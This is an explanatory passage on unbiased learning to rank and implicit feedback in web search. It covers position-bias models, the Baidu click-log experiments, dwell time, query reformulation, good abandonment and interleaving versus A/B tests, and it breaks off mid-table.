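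The ambiguity remains if a model adds a relevance score and a position score, b, instead of multiplying probabilities. Suppose result A is in first place with a click rate of 0.30, and result B is in second place with a click rate of 0.10. The two scores must then sum to the log-odds of a click, which are −0.85 for A and −2.20 for B. If b is 0 for first place, A's relevance score is −0.85. If b is −1 for second place, B's relevance score is −1.20, which is lower than A's. If b is −2 for second place, B's relevance score is −0.20, which is higher than A's.

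Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that features can resolve this even if no page ever changes position. It's enough that similar pages appear at different positions and that the relevance tower gives similar pages similar scores. Suppose two sets of parameters fit the clicks equally well, and let Δ be the difference between their values of b at a given position. For two positions, 1 and 2,

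|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ≤ 2L × (distance between x₁ and x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the features of a page seen at each position, and L is the most that a relevance score can change per unit of distance. If L is 4 and the pages are only 0.05 apart, the two differences can be at most 0.4 apart. The two explanations of the clicks on A and B are 1 apart, so at least one of them would have to be wrong.

The more features a model uses, the fewer pages are close to each other on all of them. A very flexible network can also give similar pages very different scores, which makes L large. Hager and colleagues suggest shallow networks and fewer features when an engine has no randomised data. Extra inputs to the bias tower add to the difficulty, because the data has to link every combination of input values. Five positions, three content types and two device types give 30 combinations.

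### When the old ranking makes errors worse

Researchers noticed that two-tower models did worse when the clicks came from a better search engine. *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) attributed this to the logging policy, the ranking system that was running when the clicks were logged. A good engine puts relevant pages at the top, so position predicts relevance, and the bias tower can learn some of the relevance that the relevance tower should learn. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank Needs Unconfounded Propensity Estimation* (Luo, Zou and colleagues) made a similar argument about estimates of how likely users are to examine a result.

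Hager and colleagues found this explanation incomplete, since a two-tower model already accounts for both position and the page's features. They proved that the logging policy has no effect on what the model learns if the model can describe the true click probabilities and its parameters are identifiable from the data. The policy only determines how much weight each combination of page and position gets in training, and these weights don't matter if the right parameters fit every combination perfectly.

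If the model is wrong, training has to trade some errors against others, and the policy then affects the outcome. Suppose the old engine has data on which sites are reliable and the new ranker does not. Reliable pages have a relevance of 0.6 and unreliable ones 0.2, and they are otherwise identical. Every user looks at the first result and half look at the second. Each search shows one page of each kind.

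| How often the reliable page is first | Clicks on first place | Clicks on second place | Estimated examination of second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The new ranker treats the pages as equal, so it attributes the whole difference in clicks to position. This error grows as the old ranking improves. With the last estimate, inverse propensity weighting would count a click in second place six times instead of twice. If the new ranker had data on which sites were reliable, it could compare pages of the same kind across positions in the first two rows and estimate the position effect correctly. That data wouldn't help in the last row, because each kind of page appears at only one position.

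Hager and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations based on a public dataset from Bing. Errors in the estimated effect of position grew as the old ranking became less random, and they were just as large when the old engine put the worst pages first, so uneven placement causes the problem whether the ranking is good or bad. Part of the earlier finding also arose because researchers had sorted pages by raters' grades to simulate a good engine. The features in these datasets can't fully predict the grades, so the simulated engine had information that the new ranker lacked. When Hager and colleagues used a trained ranker as the old engine instead, most of the decline disappeared.

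They propose weighting each impression by the inverse of how often the engine put that page in that position. In the middle row of the table, this would restore the correct estimate of 0.50. The weighting doesn't help if the engine never varies its ranking, and the new ranker still can't distinguish reliable pages from unreliable ones. In all these simulations, position affected clicks exactly as a two-tower model assumes, so the tests don't show what happens when people behave differently.

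### Tests on Baidu's clicks

Researchers had tested most corrections on simulated clicks. In 2022, Baidu released a log of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions, along with expert grades for about 7,000 queries. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports that Baidu found no overall benefit from four standard corrections in its first tests. But the rankers in those tests scored below a random ordering, and the position weights came from a software package instead of Baidu's data. Contestants in later competitions produced much better rankings, some of them with corrections, but didn't test whether the corrections caused the improvement.

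Hager and colleagues repeated the comparison more carefully. They removed placeholder entries, which made up over 20% of the data, and measured position bias from the log. They then trained small rerankers on about 1.8 million sessions, using features from a language model they had trained on Baidu's clicks. They also trained six language models from scratch on a larger part of the log, some with built-in corrections.

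The methods fall into three groups. Pointwise training predicts the click on each result separately, listwise training compares all the results on a page, and LambdaRank compares pairs, giving more weight to those that affect the ranking score most. This table shows the DCG of the top ten results, calculated from the experts' grades.

| Training | Correction | Small reranker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
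| Pointwise | None | 7.546 | 7.251 |
| Pointwise | Inverse propensity weights | 7.436 | 6.296 |
| Pointwise | Two towers | 7.639 | 7.456 |
| Pointwise | Expectation-maximisation | 7.657 | – |
| Listwise | None | 7.844 | 8.478 |
| Listwise | Inverse propensity weights | 7.885 | 7.450 |
| Listwise | Propensities and relevance learned together | 7.890 | 7.802 |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.233 | – |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 | – |

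Among the small rerankers, the best correction raised the score by about 0.1, while switching from pointwise training to LambdaRank raised it by 0.7. Corrections changed the language models' scores more, but mostly lowered them. The listwise model scored 8.478 without correction and 7.450 with weights. Pointwise training with weights did worse than a random order, which scores 6.693. Each language model was trained only once, with default settings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

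Every corrected pointwise reranker predicted clicks better than the uncorrected one, because it had learned that people click less further down the page. But its rankings didn't agree with the experts any more consistently.

BM25, a plain keyword formula, reached 9.544 without any training, higher than every click-trained model in the table. Hager and colleagues also trained rerankers with the BM25 score as one of their inputs, and the best of those reached 7.810, lower than BM25 alone.

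Later work has closed little of this gap. *RewardRank* (2025), whose method learns from whether a user clicked any result on a page, reports 8.42 on the same test.

### Why better click prediction didn't help

Hager and colleagues considered six explanations. The simplest is that Baidu's users have no position bias to correct, but four ways of estimating it gave similar results, with a steep drop after the top positions. They also thought this agreement made a lack of identifiability unlikely, which is reasonable but not conclusive. By their own account, the engine probably moved pages in this log based on information about the context, not at random. If so, a page's relevance may have changed along with its position, and the estimates could share the same error.

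Another possibility is that users behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. Hager and colleagues doubted that this could cancel the whole benefit, because simple corrections still helped somewhat in earlier simulations of more complicated users. But Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found some support for this possibility in Baidu's log, where about two-thirds of the sessions with a click had exactly one and only 1.2% had more than two. They argue that people often leave relevant results unclicked because they already have what they need.

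Their method therefore also weights each page of results by its estimated chance of getting a click. It scored an NDCG of 0.502, compared with 0.495 without correction and 0.493 with position weights alone. The improvement is statistically significant but small. A method that treats unclicked results in prominent positions as more likely to be bad scored only 0.409, far below BM25's 0.477. The other click-trained rankers all beat BM25 in this test, but their inputs included a relevance score from a separate language model, so the result doesn't show that clicks alone are enough to beat BM25.

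The strength of Baidu's existing engine could also be the cause. de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, trained a model to imitate the engine's ranking. The imitation agreed with the expert grades better than a random order did, with an NDCG of 0.353 against 0.317, so position and relevance were probably correlated in the log. But two methods designed to handle this correlation had DCGs of 7.49 and 7.43, below the ordinary two-tower model's 7.62 and close to the 7.46 of a model with no correction. The ordinary model also did no worse on queries that the imitation ranked well. The evidence is mixed, though, because methods of this kind did bring small gains on the smaller Baidu dataset used by Yu and colleagues.

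A mismatch between training and testing seems more important. The clicks come from the top ten results, most of which are roughly on topic, while the graded pages come from the engine's top 1,000 candidates. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appear in the training data. Training on clicks therefore gives a ranker little practice at rejecting irrelevant pages, a task that a word-matching formula does well. When Yu and colleagues compared clicks with language-model labels, they added ten known irrelevant pages to the TianGong-ST test. The click-trained ranker's score fell much further than the label-trained ranker's, but it improved when training also included irrelevant pages.

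The last explanation is that users and annotators disagree about which pages are good, perhaps because annotators don't know what each searcher needed. In de Haan and Hager's test, a ranker trained on a much smaller set of expert grades scored 10.95, compared with 7.62 for the best click-trained one. That gap may partly reflect disagreement, but the expert-trained ranker had also learned from the same kind of candidate pages it was tested on, so some of its lead must come from the mismatch between the click-trained rankers' training and test pages.

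The disagreement also isn't general, since on frequent queries the click-trained rankers tested by Yu and colleagues agreed with human grades slightly better than the label-trained ones did. Clicks, when there are enough of them, therefore seem to reflect much of what annotators look for. But correcting for position alone made almost no difference in the same study's tests on TianGong-ST, where the score was 0.866 with the correction and 0.867 without it.

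### Reports from live systems

In live experiments on arXiv and Google's personal search, by contrast, corrected rankers beat uncorrected ones. Companies have also adopted the methods. The 2025 paper by Hager and colleagues cites two-tower models for video recommendations at YouTube and for search at Airbnb and Yandex, but adoption doesn't show how much the correction itself contributes.

In the live experiments, users rather than annotators decided which ranking was better, and both rankers faced the same searches and candidate pages. This design avoids two of the problems with the Baidu test, but a ranker that has learned what attracts clicks can more easily be mistaken for one that has learned what is useful. Companies also choose which experiments to publish, and failed corrections are less likely to appear.

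Some of the gains were small, especially in Google's file search. They were larger in email search, which suits these methods unusually well because outside raters can't read people's mail and users usually know which message they want.

The findings are therefore compatible, because a correction could improve Baidu's results for its users without improving agreement with its annotators. An interleaving test on Baidu's live traffic could check this, but the public dataset can't, because it has no clicks for most of the queries the annotators graded.

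## Dwell time, rewritten queries and searches without a click

People click on a result before they have seen the page, so even after correction for position, a click shows only that the caption looked promising. What the user does next can show whether the page was any good. They may stay and read, come straight back, type a new query or stop searching. The Bayesian network click model uses one such clue when it treats the last click in a session as the successful one.

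### The 30-second rule

Dwell time is the time between clicking a result and returning to the results page or moving on. Morita and Shinoda's news filter and Direct Hit both used versions of it in the 1990s. Search engineers usually count a click as satisfied if its dwell time is at least 30 seconds. Kim, Hassan and colleagues, in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (2014), trace this rule to a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues at Microsoft.

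Fox and colleagues used a browser that recorded what people did and asked them to rate their satisfaction as they searched. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) reports that in this study short visits were associated with dissatisfaction and long visits with satisfaction, and that the good predictions came from combining clicks, dwell time and the way a session ended. The 30-second rule uses clicks and dwell time but leaves out how the session ended.

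It is easy to find exceptions to the rule that satisfied searchers stay longer on a page. In Kim and colleagues' data, someone searching for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a page that didn't help, because medical text takes a while to read whether or not it is relevant. Someone who wanted a side dish for chicken parm was satisfied after 19 seconds. Hassan and colleagues describe a user who searched for an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, and spent 36 seconds on a page about a different accident from two years earlier. The user then searched again with a longer description of the right one.

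### Reading time in everyday use

A year before Fox's study, Kelly and Belkin had reported much less encouraging results in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004). They gave laptops to seven PhD students and logged everything the students did on them for fourteen weeks. Each week the students sorted the pages they had viewed into tasks, which they named themselves, and rated each page's usefulness for its task from 1 to 7. The tasks ranged from writing a dissertation to buying a mandolin.

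Display time was significantly related to usefulness for only one of the seven students, but it varied significantly by task for five. One spent longer on news pages than on shopping pages, and another spent longer on news than on job adverts. Some students also read more slowly than others whatever they were doing.

Seven people are too few to rule out a link between time and usefulness, and Kelly and Belkin did not claim that their results would generalise. The logging software often failed, which left one student with fewer than 100 usable times. The students also gave fairly high ratings on average, so there were relatively few useless pages to compare with the useful ones. But the differences between tasks are a problem for any single threshold. If a student normally spends a minute on a news story and ten seconds on a shop's page, a 30-second rule will count nearly all the news as useful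 and nearly all the shopping as useless.

An engine could set a different dwell-time threshold for each task or each person. White and Kelly (2006) tried both on logs from a long-term study of people's ordinary browsing. Tailoring the threshold to the task improved the results, but tailoring it to the user made them worse, perhaps because a personal threshold averages over everything the person does and so fits none of their tasks well. To use task thresholds, an engine first has to work out what the person is trying to do.

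### Leaving a page as a kind of failure

Engineers who study machine parts ask how the risk of failure changes with age. Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, asked the same about visits to web pages, with leaving the page as the failure. They used the Weibull distribution, in which the probability density of a visit of t seconds is

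f(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1) × e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ is measured in seconds and stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape k determines how the risk of leaving changes during the visit. That risk, called the hazard rate, is

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

If k is 1, the rate of leaving is constant, so someone who has read for a minute is as likely to leave in the next second as someone who has just arrived. Dwell times then follow the simpler exponential distribution, which earlier work on page importance had assumed. If k is above 1, the rate rises with time, as it does for parts that wear out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, as it does for parts with hidden defects that show up early.

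This table compares two values of k for a page with a λ of 30 seconds.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who leave within 5 seconds | 15% | 27% |
| Visitors still there after 30 seconds | 37% | 37% |
| Of those, still there after another 30 seconds | 37% | 57% |

Liu and colleagues fitted Weibull and exponential distributions to two weeks of logs from a browser plug-in, covering 205,873 pages with at least 10,000 visits each. On held-out visits, the Weibull distribution fitted better on more than 85% of pages. The fitted k was below 1 on 98.5% of pages, which means that visitors became less likely to leave the longer they stayed. Liu and colleagues suspect that people first skim a page to decide whether it is worth reading, and stay longer if they decide it is. The typical k was lower for educational pages (0.65) than for pages about vehicles (0.80), so people may screen serious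 pages more harshly than entertaining ones.

The curve could also have this shape if nobody changed their behaviour during a visit. If each visitor left at a constant rate, but some had higher rates than others, those with high rates would tend to leave first, and the average rate among the remaining visitors would fall over time. This explanation is hard to distinguish from skimming in logs that pool thousands of visitors.

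They also trained a model to predict λ and k from a page's words, size and loading time. Its predictions fitted the visits better than average values did on 724 of 955 test pages, so an engine could estimate how long people will stay on a page with no visit history. The model better describes when people leave, but the study had no satisfaction ratings to show whether they left satisfied.

### Separate curves for satisfied and dissatisfied clicks

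Kim and colleagues added that missing part. Instead of one curve per page, they fitted two for each type of search, one for satisfied clicks and one for dissatisfied clicks. The method has five steps:

1. Describe each click by 600 yes-or-no attributes, which cover the topic of the query, the type of query, the topic of the page and its reading difficulty.
2. Use decision trees to find combinations of attributes that help to separate satisfied from dissatisfied clicks, such as business queries that lead to difficult pages. This gave 269 groups of clicks.
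3. In each group, fit one gamma distribution to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks. Like the Weibull, the gamma distribution has a shape and a scale. Groups that fitted badly were dropped, which left 213.
4. Train a model to predict the two curves for any new click from the query and page.
5. Compare the click's actual dwell time with both curves, and give the results to a classifier that decides whether the user was satisfied.

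Fitting so many curves takes more labelled clicks than people could provide, so the researchers labelled 91,000 automatically, counting a user as dissatisfied with a click if they then reworded the query. They tested the classifier on 3,204 other clicks that human assessors had judged. The assessors had judged half of them satisfying, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information available to the classifier | Without the fitted curves | With the fitted curves |
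|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | 56.8% | 70.0% |
| Features of the query and page | 73.7% | 80.9% |
| Both | 74.2% | 80.7% |

In the first column, plain dwell time alone was only about seven points better than guessing, and adding it to the query and page features made no significant difference. The fitted curves then added about seven points, which suggests that dwell time is much more useful once the engine has an estimate of how long that type of page normally takes.

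Some of this gain may come from information carried over from the 91,000 extra clicks rather than from what the user did this time. Five of the eleven inputs that Kim and colleagues derived from the curves describe only the curves and don't use the click's own dwell time.

The point where the two curves cross also depends on reading difficulty. Dwell times above that point are more typical of satisfied clicks than of dissatisfied ones. The curves crossed at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and over 200 for difficult ones. These figures are far above 30 seconds, but they aren't replacements for the old threshold, because the curves give satisfied and dissatisfied clicks equal weight, whereas assessors judged 82.8% of clicks in the original sample satisfied.

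As a made-up example, suppose satisfied visits to a certain type of page last 200 seconds on average and dissatisfied ones 60 seconds, and both curves have a shape parameter of 1. The curves cross at 103 seconds. A 30-second visit is more than twice as likely after a dissatisfied click as after a satisfied one. But satisfied clicks are nearly five times as common overall, so about two out of three 30-second visits are still satisfied.

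The automatic labels may also have raised the crossing points. The program that detected reworded queries relied partly on the time between queries, so clicks with a quick follow-up were more likely to be labeled dissatisfied.

### Three ways to time a visit

A search engine's servers can record only what happens on the engine's pages. If someone clicks a result, follows two links from there, answers an email and then searches again, the server log shows one long gap between the click and the next search. Software in the browser can record when the person left the first page. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim et al., 2014) gives the example of a search for "Garfield" in which the dwell time was 145 seconds as measured by the server and 40 as measured by the browser.

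One study compared three measures of dwell time on 3,204 clicks by users of a Bing toolbar. Half of the clicks were judged satisfied. The server measure runs from the click to the user's next click or query on the search engine. The browser measure covers only the time spent on the clicked page. The trail measure adds the time spent on any pages the user reached by following links from that page.

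| Measure | Average for satisfied clicks | Average for dissatisfied clicks | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 265 s | 179 s | 56.8% |
| Browser, clicked page only | 72 s | 68 s | 50.9% |
| Trail | 287 s | 155 s | 60.1% |

The browser measure of time on the clicked page comes closest to reading time, but on its own it was almost useless for identifying satisfied users. They stayed less than four seconds longer on average than dissatisfied users. A reader may quickly leave a good page through a useful link, and the browser measure counts this as a short visit. The server measure includes time spent on email and other distractions, but it also includes time on the pages that the click led to.

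This may partly explain why Kelly and Belkin found so little, since they too timed each page separately in the browser. They also had times from a proxy, a server that handled the students' page requests. For the 2,776 pages timed both ways, the correlation was 0.013, practically zero. A proxy records page requests, so it can't show when a student has switched to a word processor. The two 2014 papers and the 2004 one all use the term dwell time or display time, but their results can't be compared without knowing where the time was measured.

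Using all three measures together raised accuracy to 67.2%. A short time on the page with a long trail probably means something different from a short time on both. Adding features of the query raised accuracy to 75.2%, compared with 63.4% for the query features alone. Most engines can't collect all three measures, because only some users install such software and agree to share its data. The server measure is available for everyone who comes back. The server has no second event to measure from for users who never return, and they may well be the ones who found what they wanted.

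### Query chains

People who return to the search results often enter a new query. A new query for the same need is called a query reformulation, and a series of them is a query chain. In an eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues, Cornell students needed an average of 2.2 queries per question in the second phase, and about 40% of their queries got no clicks.

Rules such as Click > Skip Above can only compare results on the same page, so they can't help when none of the results is good. In that case, an engine can learn from query chains. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that page is probably a good answer to "oed" too, even if "oed" doesn't appear on it. The engine could learn this even if it had never shown the page for the first query.

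Joachims and colleagues tested several rules that prefer a result from a later query to one from an earlier query in the same chain. The table shows how often the rules' preferences matched the judges'. The first two columns of figures compare them with judgements of the abstracts, and the last with judgements of the full pages.

| Preferred result | Over | Normal order | Reversed list | Full pages |
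|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked in a later query | Skipped in an earlier query | 84.5% | 54.6% | 68.0% |
| Clicked in a later query | Clicked in an earlier query | 61.9% | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| Clicked in a later query | Top result of an earlier query with no clicks | 86.4% | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Clicked in a later query | Top two results of an earlier query with no clicks | 88.9% | 86.8% | 84.5% |
| Top result of a later query | Top result of an earlier query | 65.3% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

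The rules for earlier queries with no clicks did best, and on full pages they came close to the judges' 86.4% agreement with each other. They assume that the user looked at the top two results and rejected both, which fits the eye-tracking data. The rule that uses skipped results was much weaker, perhaps because people choosing from the later list can't see the earlier one and have to compare from memory.

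The last row, which involves no clicks, shows that the top result usually got better as the students reworded their queries. A student who always clicked the top result would therefore have produced preferences that were right about 69% of the time. That is a fairer baseline than 50% for the rules in the third and fourth rows, which exceed it by about 15 points on full pages.

The researchers knew which queries belonged together because they had set the questions, but a working search engine has to infer this. On the Cornell library's search engine, a program could accurately identify queries that belonged together from the words and results they shared and the time between them. Joachims and colleagues left open whether it would work as well on the whole web.

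### Reformulation as a sign of failure

Hassan and colleagues used the next query to predict whether the user was satisfied with the current one. They took about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine's log. At least three annotators reviewed each session and judged whether the first query had succeeded.

| Query counts as successful if | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user clicked anything | 38.9% |
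| A click lasted at least 30 seconds | 56.1% |
| A click lasted at least 50 seconds | 60.6% |
| The next query is not a reformulation | 79.2% |
| Neither test fails: no reformulation, and a click of at least 30 seconds | 73.0% |
| A classifier trained on both kinds of signal predicts success | 84.2% |

About 60% of the queries in this sample had failed, so an engine that always predicted failure would have been right about that often. The 30-second rule did slightly worse. Treating a click as a sign of success would have been misleading, because by the paper's figures users clicked something in 78% of the failed queries and only 64% of the successful ones.

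The sample explains some of this. It included only queries with a follow-up in the same session, so it left out everyone who clicked a good result and stopped. A third of queries in the full log had no follow-up, so the new signal can't be used for them. Some people also give up without trying again. The annotators could also see the next query when they judged the first, so they may have relied on the same clue as the classifier, which would make reformulation look more reliable than it is.

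Better evidence comes from a separate set of 7,628 search tasks in which 218 users reported whether they had succeeded. They reported success in 90% of tasks with one query, 81% with two and 71% with five. A long chain of queries is therefore some evidence of failure, although most five-query tasks succeeded.

### Repair and exploration

People also type new queries because the last one worked. Someone who searches for "christmas crafts for kids" and then for "easy snowman christmas crafts" is exploring, and the first results may have been excellent. By contrast, someone who searches for "la map" hoping for Louisiana and gets Los Angeles will probably try "louisiana map" to repair the search, because the first results didn't meet the same need. An engine that counts both new queries as signs of failure will mark down results that led people to explore further.

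Timing partly separates the two. Using a week of logs, Hassan and colleagues grouped pairs of consecutive queries by whether they shared a word and whether the second came within five minutes. For each group, they compared how often the first query led to a click with a dwell time of at least 30 seconds against the average for all pairs.

| | Queries share a word | No shared word |
|---|---|---|
| Second query within five minutes | 30% below average | 20% above average |
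| Second query after five minutes | 40% above average | 1% below average |

A similarly worded query suggested dissatisfaction only when it came soon after the previous one. After a longer gap, similar queries were associated with more long clicks than any other combination of wording and timing. The study's simplest rule therefore treats a similar query within five minutes as a sign of dissatisfaction.

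Counting shared words can mislead, though. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four of their five words but are about different things. Hassan and colleagues used a program to group words into phrases, so that "new york city" counts as one item and the two queries share only half their content. They also matched misspellings and related words, and compared the two queries' results. Their full model agreed with annotators 87.2% of the time about which queries were reformulations, compared with 77.1% for a simple rule based on shared words and time.

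Changes between queries can also indicate whether a search succeeded. In the self-rated tasks, the last two queries differed more in successful searches than in failed ones. One successful user made several queries about practice tests for the GRE, an admissions exam, and then searched for "powerprep", a term from a page they had just read. In failed tasks, people mostly rephrased the same request. They also waited less time between queries, an average of 73 seconds compared with 91 in successful tasks. A new term taken from a page the user has just visited suggests that the page was useful, even though the search continued.

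A reworded query doesn't always mean that the ranking was poor when the engine learned it. Kiseleva, Crestan and colleagues (2014) give the example of "CIKM conference", an annual event. In 2013, most clicks went to that year's site, and users were satisfied with it. A year later the page was out of date, but its old clicks still counted in its favor. Kiseleva and colleagues expected such changes to make users reword their queries, so an engine could use a sudden rise in reformulations to detect old clicks that no longer apply.

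### Searches without a click

A search can succeed without a click or a second query if the results page itself meets the user's need, for example by showing the weather. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) at Google named this "good abandonment". Until then, engineers had generally treated a search without a click as a failure.

Li and colleagues examined abandoned queries on computers and phones in three locales. They could not ask the users, so they looked for queries that a results page could plausibly have answered. These made up a significant share of abandoned queries, and the share was significantly higher on phones than on computers in every locale. The study measures how often good abandonment was possible, not how often users actually found their answers on the page.

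Good abandonment, where a user doesn't click because the results page already answered the query, can make several signals misleading at once. Hassan and colleagues describe a user who looks up the heights of one celebrity after another. If the answer appears at the top of each page, the log shows a quick series of similar queries with no clicks, just as it would if the user were having serious trouble finding an answer.

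To tell the cases apart, engineers need a record of what people do on the results page. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, used touch gestures and how long parts of the page were on screen. A phone shows only a small part of the page at once, so scrolling gives a rough idea of what the user was reading. Their model identified good abandonment with 75% accuracy, significantly better than a model that used only the queries and the session. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, point out that earlier work had tested its predictions only on hand-labelled data, not in the measures search engines use to judge live changes.

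These studies dealt mostly with queries that a short fact could answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) lists weather, flights and currency among the common answer types on phones. A search engine could treat such queries as exceptions and keep using clicks for the rest. AI summaries make this harder because they can answer almost any kind of question, including questions that used to send people to several pages.

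In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared clicks on Google results pages with and without an AI summary, using browsing data that 900 American adults had agreed to share for March of that year. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

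The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them more often for longer searches and questions, some of which might have had few clicks anyway. An experiment could measure the summaries' effect by removing them from a random half of the searches that would normally show one. Pew also recorded what people did but not whether they were satisfied, so its figures don't show how many of these abandonments were good.

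An engine that learns from clicks gets less and less evidence about the pages listed below a summary when the summary can answer the search. The remaining clicks come disproportionately from people who found the summary inadequate or wanted to check it. A click model fitted to older results pages would attribute the missing clicks to less attractive results, although many users may never have looked at those results.

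A missing click is also weak evidence about the summary. Someone who reads a correct summary and leaves satisfied produces the same log entry as someone who reads a wrong one and believes it. With an ordinary result, the second person might have clicked, seen that the page didn't support the claim, and come back to search again.

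## Comparing two search systems by what users do

Before a search engine adopts a new ranker, its engineers usually try it on live users. The standard method is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old system or the new one and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Engineers' guesses are a poor substitute for testing because, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were supposed to improve.

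Most improvements to a mature engine are small, so the tests need a lot of traffic. Suppose 60% of searches get a click and a new ranker raises this to 60.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

searches, where p is the share with a click and d is the difference. That comes to about 427,000 searches per group, and an effect half as large would need four times as many. The formula treats every search as independent. One person's searches tend to resemble each other, so a real test needs more.

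Early results can mislead. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after 21 days. As more data comes in, the cumulative result drifts back towards zero. If the first day was bad by chance, this drift looks like a steady improvement, and the people who built the feature are tempted to conclude that users are getting used to it.

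### Clicks, speed and abandonment

An A/B test shows that a measure changed, but engineers still have to decide whether the change is good. More clicks per query could mean that several results were useful or that the first ones were disappointing. A quick first click could mean that the top result was excellent or that a caption was misleading. The abandonment rate, the share of searches without a click, includes both failed searches and good abandonment, where users found what they needed on the results page.

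Sometimes the click count is wrong. Kohavi and colleagues describe a change that ran extra code whenever a user clicked a result. It slowed users down slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. The site logged a click through a small request that the browser sent as the user left the page, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled that request when the next page began to load. Safari sometimes lost more than half of these requests. The delay gave them more time to arrive, so the log missed fewer clicks, while users behaved much as before. Internet Explorer didn't cancel the requests, so a rise that appeared only in other browsers suggested that the change had affected the logging.

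In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested whether such measures could identify the better of two rankers. They needed rankers whose order of quality they already knew, so they made arXiv's search engine worse in steps. In one series they swapped two, and then four, of the top five results with lower-ranked ones. In the other they removed the engine's weights for different parts of a paper's record, and then also shuffled the top results.

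None of the eight measures tested on arXiv, including the number of clicks, the rate of query reformulation and the abandonment rate, reliably reflected the known order of the rankers' quality. Both tested methods of interleaving the rankers' results got the order right. With far more traffic, some of the eight measures might have worked too. But arXiv's degraded rankers probably differed much more in quality than the versions a commercial engine normally compares, so the measures failed on a fairly easy test.

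*Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (Linden, 2008) reports the researchers' main explanation, that searchers find it easier to show a relative preference than an absolute one. Interleaving also removes much of the variation between people, because the same person with the same need chooses between both rankers' results. In an A/B test, differences between users who click on everything and users who hardly click at all can hide a small effect.

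### Picking teams

The most common version is team-draft interleaving, which works like two captains picking teams. Suppose the old ranker returns pages P, Q, R, S and the new one returns Q, T, P, U. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first, and each adds its highest-ranked page that isn't already in the merged list.

| Place in merged list | Ranker picking | Page | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
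| 1 | Old (won the first toss) | P | Its top result |
| 2 | New | Q | Its top result |
| 3 | New (won the second toss) | T | Q has gone, so it takes its next result |
| 4 | Old | R | P and Q have gone |

The user sees P, Q, T, R as an ordinary page of results. If they click Q and T, the new ranker wins this search by two clicks to none. If they click P and T, it's a tie. The old ranker gets no credit for Q, even though it ranked Q second.

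The coin tosses make the comparison fair. With other tosses, the same four pages would appear in the order PQRT, QPRT or QPTR. Over many searches, each team's pages appear equally high on average, so someone who clicked at random would give both teams the same number of clicks.

Engineers can decide the overall winner by comparing total clicks or by counting the searches each ranker won. Suppose the new ranker wins 1,200 of 10,000 searches, the old one wins 1,080, and the rest are ties or have no clicks. If the rankers were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.2% of the time.

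When both lists begin with the same pages, a common refinement puts those pages at the top without assigning them to a team, since a click on them doesn't favour either ranker. This discards many clicks. *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons* (Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski, 2015) reports 38 tests on a commercial search engine in which only between 2% and 30% of the searches with clicks had a click on a page assigned to a team.

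### Less traffic, and mostly the same winner

Interleaving still needs far less traffic than A/B testing. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) provides the most thorough early evidence, combining experiments from commercial search engines and arXiv. According to Schuth and colleagues' summary, it compared five A/B tests with matching interleaving experiments, and the A/B tests needed 145 times as much data to reach statistical significance. Among the ordinary measures that Chapelle and colleagues studied, the share of results pages with a click on the top result agreed best with known outcomes.

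Schuth and colleagues found a similar gap in their 38 tests, which all compared rankers from the engine's normal development in 2014. To detect a typical difference with 80% probability, an A/B test needed between 10 million and 100 million searches, while interleaving needed between 100,000 and 1 million.

They also checked whether the two methods produced the same winner. Agreement depended heavily on the measure and on which clicks were credited. The table shows how often each method matched the result of the full A/B test. The "small A/B test" used only as many searches as interleaving did, and the last column estimates how often a second full A/B test would match the first. A program similar to Kim and colleagues' classifier identified the satisfied clicks.

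| Measure in the full A/B test | Small A/B test | Interleaving, all clicks | Interleaving, satisfied clicks | Second full A/B test |
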